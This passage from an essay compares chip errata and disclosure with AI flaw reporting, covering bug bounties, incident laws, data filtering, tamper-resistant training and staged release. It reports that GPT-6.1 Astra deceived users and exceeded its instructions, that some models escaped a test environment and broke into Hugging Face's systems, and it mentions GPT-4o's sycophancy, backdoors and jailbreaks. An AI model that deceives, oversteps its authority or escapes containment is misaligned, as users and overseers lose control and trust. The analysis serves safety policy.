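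Intel and others said they would have told the government if the story hadn't leaked. But even the notice they planned might have been too short. Microsoft, for example, had a programme that warned governments five days before it published a flaw, and this story came out six or seven days early, before that warning was due.

The long embargo didn't produce reliable fixes either. Intel's microcode updates made some computers unstable, and a Windows update prevented some AMD machines from starting. The first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read protected memory and take complete control of the machine, which was worse than the flaw it was meant to fix. Manion blamed these failures on the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, a lack of time. The chip makers had six months to prepare, but many of the companies whose products had to work with the updates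 had no warning.

Manion still judged the process "reasonably successful". Competitors had cooperated, and large service providers had protected many people at once. The main criticism was that the companies had tried too hard to prevent a leak. CERT/CC usually tells more organisations, and Manion knew of only a few leaks from them in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Manion also thought a secret this big was unlikely to last six months, and recommended shorter embargoes when more parties are involved.

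The companies seem to have taken some of this advice. Several of them told the US government about further variants more than a month before disclosing them publicly in 2018.

### What AI developers publish

An AI developer usually releases a major model with a system card, a document describing how the company tested the model and what weaknesses it found. After a serious failure, the developer may publish a postmortem, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o and Anthropic did for its serving bugs. Anthropic also published a similar incident report on the Claude models that broke into real systems.

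These documents can be more informative than an erratum. OpenAI and Anthropic explained why their tests had missed a flaw, which none of the four headings in Intel's errata covers. But a postmortem covers one failure, and a system card mostly describes the model as it was at release. No major developer appears to keep a running public list of known flaws for each version of its models. A business that has pinned a version has to gather its known faults from several places, and it won't find the ones that the developer learned of privately.

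Outsiders can report flaws through bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, or through disclosure programmes that don't pay. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public reporting channel, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that build models, just 8% had no channel.

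The policies that did mention AI were fairly consistent about flaws that expose data or a company's own property. They differed much more about what models write:

| Type of flaw | Times policies accept it | Times policies exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
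| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Some companies exclude a flaw because they regard it as expected behaviour or because nobody can reproduce it reliably, and others because they can't fix it. OpenAI's policy refers to issues that "cannot be fixed directly", and Google's policy states that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

It makes sense for an AI company not to pay for reports of flaws it can't fix, since it could end up paying for the same flaw many times. But it should still record those flaws. Intel publishes the errata in its July list even though it doesn't plan to fix most of them. If an AI company turns away reports of flaws it doesn't plan to fix, it may leave no public record of them.

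Some companies accept these reports elsewhere. Google has a separate channel for abuse risks, and Anthropic has paid people to look for universal jailbreaks. Policies that mention AI are also more likely to include a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith (67%, compared with 18% of other policies). Piao and colleagues collected their data up to August 2025, and policies were changing quickly, so the figures may be out of date.

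### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a version of coordinated disclosure for AI. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The developer would therefore have to publish a detailed statement of what the model is for. If many people used the model for something else, that use could come within the scope too. An automated check would try to reproduce each reported flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

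The panel matters because people expect models to make some mistakes, and a developer could dismiss a valid complaint by saying that the model's overall error rate is normal. One unwanted message getting past a spam filter doesn't reveal a flaw, but an easy way to get any message past it does, and the developer needs to know about it. Many cases fall between these two.

Users of a hosted model often can't see which version they are using, and once the developer has fixed a flaw, outsiders can't reproduce it. If the developer doesn't disclose the flaw, outsiders may never be able to prove that it existed.

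*Building Trust* (2024) proposed identifiers for safety flaws, modelled on CVE numbers. The person who finds a flaw would investigate it with the model's provider, and a neutral body would issue the identifier once the two had established that the flaw was a real hazard. This would work best with a cooperative provider. It is less clear what would happen if the provider denied the problem. Cattell and colleagues' panel is meant for that situation.

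In 2024, a workshop on outside evaluation of AI called for standard flaw reports, more disclosure programmes and shared systems for passing reports on. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, led a 2025 paper that argued for these changes. The paper defined flaws broadly, to include safety problems as well as security holes.

### What has changed since

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and then built one that works with many of the others. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most forms collected just the model's name or left other details to an open text box, although developers said they also needed the version, how the person had accessed the model, and the location.

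FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The third question is included because sending such material as evidence can itself be a crime. Anyone who answers yes to it gets directions to the proper authorities and can't submit the report through the system. Everyone else fills in at least six fields and at most about 30.

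The result is a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The person can download it or send it to several developers, government agencies and incident databases at once. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

The system now feeds into CERT/CC's platform for handling software flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers for AI flaws and publish notes about them. The university also set up an AI security response team in 2023, and it directs people reporting AI flaws to the same CERT/CC page used for software flaws.

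That team has found that people often report a flaw to a single vendor. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the work, says they don't check whether other companies' products have the same weakness. CERT/CC also listed challenges for internet-connected devices in its guide to disclosure, and later recognised that many of them apply to AI systems too.

Ways of reporting flaws have improved more than the practice of publishing them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. They hadn't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

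### Reports that the law requires

Some governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours |
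| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Usually 15 days at most, and less for deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |

These laws cover incidents more than flaws. An incident is an event, such as an injury or the theft of a model's weights, while a flaw may exist for years before it harms anyone. California's definition of an incident centres on catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries, so a chatbot's flattery would probably not have qualified when OpenAI discovered it.

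The reports also go to officials, not customers. California exempts them from its public records law, though it requires an anonymized annual summary. This confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it doesn't help a business decide whether to keep using a particular model. FLARE-AI doesn't currently prepare reports for regulators, so a developer that learns of a flaw through it may still have to file one separately.

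### The GPT-4o flaw as an errata entry

Intel's format shows how much a customer could have learned from a public list. Here is the sycophancy flaw of April 2025 as an entry of that kind, using what OpenAI has made public:

| Field | Entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The model may flatter users, agree with them too readily, validate their doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse | Which requests cause this, and how often |
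| Implication | Users may trust bad advice or act against their own interests | How many people it harmed, and how badly |
| Workaround | OpenAI edited the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the harm | How well the edit worked, and whether users could do anything themselves |
| Status | Withdrawn. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April | Whether the previous version and later ones have a milder form of the flaw |
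| Versions affected | The GPT-4o update released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 | An exact version number, and whether any API customers received the same weights |

Some of these gaps are also normal in a chip maker's list. Intel rarely says how often an erratum occurs or how many customers it has affected. But its entry about cold processors includes a temperature and a voltage that an engineer can check. Nobody can write an equally exact condition for sycophancy, because the same model may flatter one user and correct another.

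A developer could fill the "Problem" field with a measurement instead. It might publish a set of test conversations and report how often the model and its previous version endorsed a user's false belief. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy, so it should have such figures for newer models. Users could see from the scores whether the flaw was getting better or worse, though not whether a particular answer was sycophantic.

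The status of sycophancy is harder to settle, because every chatbot is probably a little sycophantic, whereas a chip either sends the correct signal or doesn't. OpenAI would have to choose an acceptable level of sycophancy and defend that choice before it could mark the flaw as fixed.

The version number would be easy to supply and probably the most useful addition. AMD's revision guides include a table that matches each erratum to the chip revisions it affects. With a similar table for models, a business could quickly see which flaws affect the version it uses.

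### One flaw in many companies' models

Researchers have found jailbreaks that work on models from several developers, much as Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. Manion's testimony distinguishes horizontal cases, where many vendors have to change their products independently, from vertical cases, where one vendor makes the fix and others have to pass it on. A jailbreak that works on several hosted models is horizontal, while a flaw in an open-weight model with many derivatives is mostly vertical. Developers face both problems if the same jailbreak affects both kinds of model.

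The person who finds such a flaw has to contact every developer separately, unless a coordinator does it. A company that hears first has little commercial reason to warn its competitors. It may also worry about what will happen to the information, since Amazon's report about Fable 5 led to a government order within days. In an earlier case that Piao and colleagues cite, researchers told several companies that invisible characters could make their language software fail. The researchers got little response and found that most of the companies hadn't fixed the problem.

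Telling everyone at once also has a cost. Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw during the embargo, independently of the rest. This figure is invented. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and with 50 it is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

or 39%. A leaked jailbreak may also be easier to use than a leaked processor flaw, because anyone can paste it into a chat window.

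Unlike the chip makers of 2017, developers of hosted models can often add a filter within hours. A few days may be enough for all of them to put some protection in place, even if better training takes months. A short embargo would therefore suit them well, but it would suit companies that run open-weight models much less, because those companies have to hear about the flaw, then build and test their own filter.

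### Publishing a flaw that nobody will fix

An embargo normally ends when a fix is ready. But a fix may never reach existing copies of a flawed boot ROM, or of flawed weights that people have already downloaded. The person who finds such a flaw has to decide whether publishing it would do more good than harm.

The case for secrecy is that disclosure helps attackers more than anyone else. Manion warned that telling the public about a problem without offering a defence gives attackers an advantage. For most flaws this advantage shrinks as people install the update, but for a flaw in a boot ROM it lasts as long as the devices do. Many owners will never read the announcement, and some who do can't afford a new phone. Publication could also let ordinary thieves use a flaw that only a few experts had known about.

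However, secrecy works only if nobody else finds the flaw, and separate groups of researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown at about the same time. Intelligence agencies and criminals also look for such flaws and don't announce what they find. Owners who know about a flaw can protect themselves without a fix, for example by replacing the phone, and someone buying a second-hand phone can choose a newer one. They can't make these choices if only the manufacturer and the attackers know about the flaw.

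For the boot ROM, it is better to publish which devices have the flaw, what an attacker could do with it, and that the attacker must have the device in hand. Owners need this information, but not the attack code, and turning the information into a working attack takes considerable skill. Other researchers may eventually write the code, but withholding it gives owners more time.

With downloaded weights, it is harder to describe a flaw without also showing people how to exploit it, because a jailbreak may be only a few sentences long. But the publisher of an open-weight model doesn't know who has the weights, so it can reach most holders only by announcing the flaw publicly, whereas Apple can message the owners of affected phones.

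Whether to publish a flaw should depend on whom it harms. Suppose a model has a backdoor, so that a secret phrase makes it write insecure code. The backdoor harms the model's holders, so they have good reason to act, and they can retrain the model, block the phrase or switch to another model. People who have built derivatives also need the exact phrase to test whether their versions inherited the backdoor. Attackers could use a published phrase against holders who do nothing, but keeping it secret would leave every holder exposed to whoever planted it. It is therefore better to publish the phrase, after warning the largest hosts.

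Disclosure should work differently when the flaw is that the model helps people do something dangerous. Publishing a new jailbreak for downloaded weights may add little risk, because people can already remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. But if it became known that a certain model gives accurate instructions for making a weapon, malicious people would know which one to download. Honest people with copies of the model would gain little from the details, so the finder should give those privately to the publisher, the largest hosts and the relevant government agency. The public notice could then include only the affected versions and a general description of the risk, although even that might prompt some people to look for the flaw.

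A short embargo can be worthwhile even if no fix is coming. Cloud companies can use the time to add filters or move customers to another model, and websites that host the weights can take them down. A phone maker can stop selling the affected devices. But people will keep buying the phones and downloading the model until they hear about the flaw, so the embargo should last only as long as these steps take.

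## Preparing for repair before release

Whether a maker can offer a fix after release depends partly on what it did beforehand, when changes were still easy to make. Chip makers have had decades to learn which preparations help, while AI developers have had only a few years. Developers who publish their model weights need to prepare the most because they can do so little after release.

### Proving part of a chip correct

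A test shows that a design works for the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to show that a design meets its specification for every input.

Division is a good candidate for proof because nobody could test it completely. In the common double-precision format, each number has a 52-bit fraction, so there are $2^{104}$ possible pairs of fractions. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 640 trillion years to check them all.

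Formal verification existed before 1994, but the Pentium recall gave manufacturers a commercial reason to use it. AMD worked with outside researchers on a computer-checked proof of the division routine in its K5 processor, which went on sale in 1996. Intel later ran thousands of proofs on the Pentium 4. It caught nearly 8,000 bugs before making the first chips, and found a little over 100 of them through these proofs. Intel's engineers thought their other checks would have missed about 20 of those, including two errors in addition and multiplication that could have caused another embarrassment like the division bug.

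For the first Core i7 processors, released in 2008, Intel went further and used proof instead of its usual testing to check the unit that carries out arithmetic and other basic operations. Checking this one part of the chip took about 20 person-years.

A whole processor is too complex to verify this way, since each extra bit of memory can double the number of states a proof has to cover. Engineers therefore verify units separately, and bugs remain in how the units interact. The Pentium 4 still had 109 published errata by 2005. Proofs about a chip's logic also don't cover wear. The disk ports on Intel's 2011 chipset worked when new and failed later.

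### Leaving room for later changes

Designers also prepare for the bugs they will miss, for example by adding a switch that can turn off a new or risky feature. In August 2014, Intel disclosed a bug in TSX, a feature of its Haswell processors that helped programs coordinate work on shared data. Intel released a microcode update that disabled TSX. Programs could keep running because TSX had never guaranteed that an operation would succeed, so they already needed another way to do the same work. Customers who had bought the chip for TSX lost the feature they had paid for.

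A switch takes up very little silicon, but it makes testing harder. Twenty independent switches have more than a million combinations, and nobody will test them all. Changes to a processor's configuration are among the most common triggers of errata, so some switches may cause bugs.

Designers also have to decide how much space to reserve for microcode patches before they know what will go wrong. If they reserve too little, they may not have room to patch every later bug, as could happen on AMD's K8 with its eight triggers. Reserving too much takes up silicon that they could have used to make every chip faster. Programmable detectors would extend patching beyond microcode, but they would need some extra circuitry.

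Designers also make a new stepping cheaper by scattering unconnected spare logic gates around the chip. If fixing a bug takes a few more gates, engineers can connect the spares by changing some of the upper wiring layers and keep the transistor patterns underneath. The factory may be able to use wafers it has already partly processed. Spare gates don't help anyone who already owns the chip, but they make the manufacturer more willing to correct a bug before launch.

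### Trial chips

Before selling a processor, the manufacturer makes trial versions and runs real operating systems and programs on them. Trial chips are valuable because simulating a processor is extremely slow. All the simulation Intel did before making the first Pentium 4 covered only a few minutes of a real chip's running time. If a trial chip fails, engineers can correct the design in another stepping before customers encounter the bug.

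Tests on trial chips can still miss faults that appear only under rare conditions or after a long time. The timer bug in AMD's EPYC Rome processors took almost three years of running to appear, and no manufacturer will run a trial chip for that long. Engineers can also see much less inside a real chip than in a simulation, so finding the cause of a crash may take them weeks.

### From hosted access to open weights

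An AI developer's nearest equivalent to a trial chip is a release to a limited group. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a range of release options between fully closed and fully open, and suggests that developers watch how people use a model at each stage before going further. A developer might begin with its own staff, then invite selected testers, host the model for the public, let customers fine-tune it through the API, and publish the weights. It can reverse any of these steps except publishing the weights.

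OpenAI used an early form of staged release for GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and looked for signs of misuse in between. In July 2025 it postponed its next open-weight language model to do more safety testing. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Aidan Clark, who led the project, as saying "our bar for an open source model is high". OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, the following month.

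Hosting a model before releasing its weights can reveal common mistakes, unexpected uses and jailbreaks while the developer can still correct them. It reveals less about deliberate misuse, because a low rate of abuse may be due to the developer's filters and account checks, which anyone with the weights can remove. Offering fine-tuning through an API gives a better but still limited idea of what people with the weights might do, because the developer can inspect the training data and refuse suspicious jobs.

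### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning certain things in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all the data and others after removing text related to biological threats.

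The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of pretraining. For the final stage of training, another version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

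The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. More importantly, the missing knowledge was hard to restore, even when the researchers trained the models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

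Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of 2,000 books, but only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. An attacker would need a lot of relevant text but wouldn't need an AI company's budget.

The filter could not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt, such as a relevant document found by a search tool. The researchers therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences, although none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

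The experiment also measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with questions about related but harmless biology. The models were small, and the researchers hadn't tried to make them competitive with other models of their size. A larger model might learn more from the traces of a subject that a filter misses, or work out some of the missing facts from permitted material.

Other evidence on filtering is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite weak results for narrow scientific topics, as well as a study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI that found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering can work, but its success may depend heavily on how the developer does it. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used, so it is hard to tell why some attempts succeeded and others failed.

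Filtering is probably most useful for a distinct field that most users don't need. Cybersecurity is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover that a filter was badly designed only at the end of a long training run and have to start again, much as a chip maker may need a new stepping.

### Training a model to resist alteration

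Once a model is trained, it is too late for filtering, but the developer can still use tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make the model hard to alter for harmful purposes.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with two methods of this kind. Circuit breaking changes the model's internal activity on harmful requests so that it no longer resembles the activity that produced a useful answer. It is meant to leave the processing of ordinary requests unchanged. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

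Before anyone tampered with the model, these methods suppressed the unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering did, but further training undid them much sooner. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo current methods in minutes with just dozens of training examples. A likely reason is that these methods only suppress abilities the model still has, so an attacker doesn't have to teach it anything new.

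Circuit breaking did help in one case where filtering failed. It made the model less able to use dangerous information in the prompt, so it may be worth adding to a filtered model. Enough further training can undo any safeguard, so Casper and colleagues see the practical aim as making harmful fine-tuning too much trouble. This might deter someone with little skill or money, but probably not a well-funded group.

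### Testing the model that an attacker could make

If people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, a safety test of the original model is weak evidence of what they could do with it. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends that testers with full access to a model fine-tune it for harmful purposes and measure the result before anyone publishes the weights. It considers these audits and control of the training data the two most important measures for open-weight models.

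In 2025, Wallace and colleagues made private versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as they could manage in biology and cybersecurity, and compared them with other models. The altered versions did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. They were slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish the weights.

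This is much better evidence than a test of whether the original model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than most people who would download gpt-oss, but those people would have years to work on it and could use methods invented after OpenAI ran its tests. The company had an interest in releasing the model, which is a good reason to let outsiders repeat such tests beforehand.

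Releasing gpt-oss was defensible mainly because even the altered versions weren't very dangerous. That reasoning wouldn't support publishing a much more capable model that people could alter just as easily. The result also doesn't show that gpt-oss had effective safeguards.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also decide that a finished model isn't good enough to release in any form. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a hosted model it had planned to launch in October. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the company confirmed the model had failed to meet its safety standards in internal tests.

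The problems were in how the model behaved when working on tasks for a user. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original instructions without checking with the user.

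OpenAI had tested whether the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, would exceed its authority when a task was difficult or impossible. It never did, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Such progress can evidently reverse from one version to the next, so a developer has to repeat the tests for every release.

OpenAI had already slowed its work on Astra models that summer. In July, some of its other models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks while it improved how it isolated and monitored its training systems, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI also delayed the first Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model's cybersecurity abilities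 had reached the company's "critical" danger level.

Outside experts mostly approved of the September decision. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, who compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

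Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, welcomed the decision but said such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training the model to do better on the tests it had failed might not solve the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, wanted governments to set enforceable rules and thought slowing development was irrelevant.

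OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after confirming the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model, so for most users the cancellation meant a delay of about a month or two. Barez's warning applies to the new model too, because better results on the two evaluations would not by themselves prove that it behaves well elsewhere.

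### When waiting is worth the cost

A developer can withdraw a hosted model after launch, as OpenAI could have done with GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody can recall published weights. Tse and colleagues argue that test results should therefore raise concern at a lower level of dangerous capability for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious hidden flaw. A sound model would bring 100 units of benefit. A flawed one would do 500 units of net harm if the developer published its weights, but only 20 if the developer hosted the model and could switch it off quickly. Testing for three more months would lose 10 units of benefit through delay and have an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If the tests find it, the developer cancels the release.

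| | Open weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of releasing now | 90 − 50 = 40 | 90 − 2 = 88 |
| Average result of testing first | 90 − 10 − 10 = 70 | 90 − 0.4 − 10 = 79.6 |

In the second row, the chance of releasing a flawed model falls from 10% to 2%. Testing first is 30 units better for the open-weight model but 8.4 units worse for the hosted model. Although the developer has the same evidence in both cases, it should release the hosted model and keep testing the open-weight one.

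More generally, it is worth waiting if

$$p \times d \times H > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of a flaw, $d$ is the chance that more testing will find it, $H$ is the harm from releasing a flawed model, and $c$ is the cost of the delay. In this example, the developer should delay the open-weight release unless it can get the chance of a flaw below 2.5%. For the hosted model, the threshold is 62.5%. That second figure looks reckless, and it would be if switching off the model didn't really limit the harm to 20 units.

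Staged release reduces the loss from waiting. If the developer hosts the model during the three months, people can use it, and the developer learns from their use as well as from its own tests. The loss might then be three units instead of ten, which strengthens the case for publishing the weights later.

### Objections to waiting

Delaying release can do more harm than a developer expects. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Other people need a model that works without an internet connection or keeps sensitive data on site, which a hosted version can't offer. In the example, publishing the weights immediately would be better if a three-month delay did more than 40 units of harm.

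Waiting also has no value unless the developer learns something. If $d$ is zero, a longer delay only postpones the same risk. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, makes a similar point about slowing AI development. She argues that companies need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which may differ between models, so a fixed delay would not serve that purpose.

Another objection is that switching off a hosted model doesn't undo the damage an agent has already done. If a flawed hosted model could also do 500 units of harm before anyone stopped it, the developer should wait just as it would for open weights. This is a good reason to test agents more strictly than ordinary chatbots, and it makes OpenAI's caution about GPT-6.1 Astra easier to justify. But it does little to support publishing weights, because a developer can at least stop a hosted model from repeating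 the harm.

The remaining objection is that comparable weights may already be public. If malicious people can download another model that is just as useful to them, publishing one more adds little harm. In the example, cutting $H$ from 500 to 100 would reduce the benefit of testing to eight units, less than the loss from the delay. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open-weight models was partly a test of this argument.

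The argument holds for a capability that other models already provide, but it doesn't cover every flaw. A model that has a backdoor or writes insecure code can harm the people who install it even if a hundred similar models are available. Small increases in capability can also add up. If each new open-weight model is 5% more capable at some dangerous task than the best one before it, every publisher could call its own contribution minor, but after 15 releases the newest model would be about twice as capable as the first. A publisher should therefore compare its model with a fixed danger level as well as with the latest rival.
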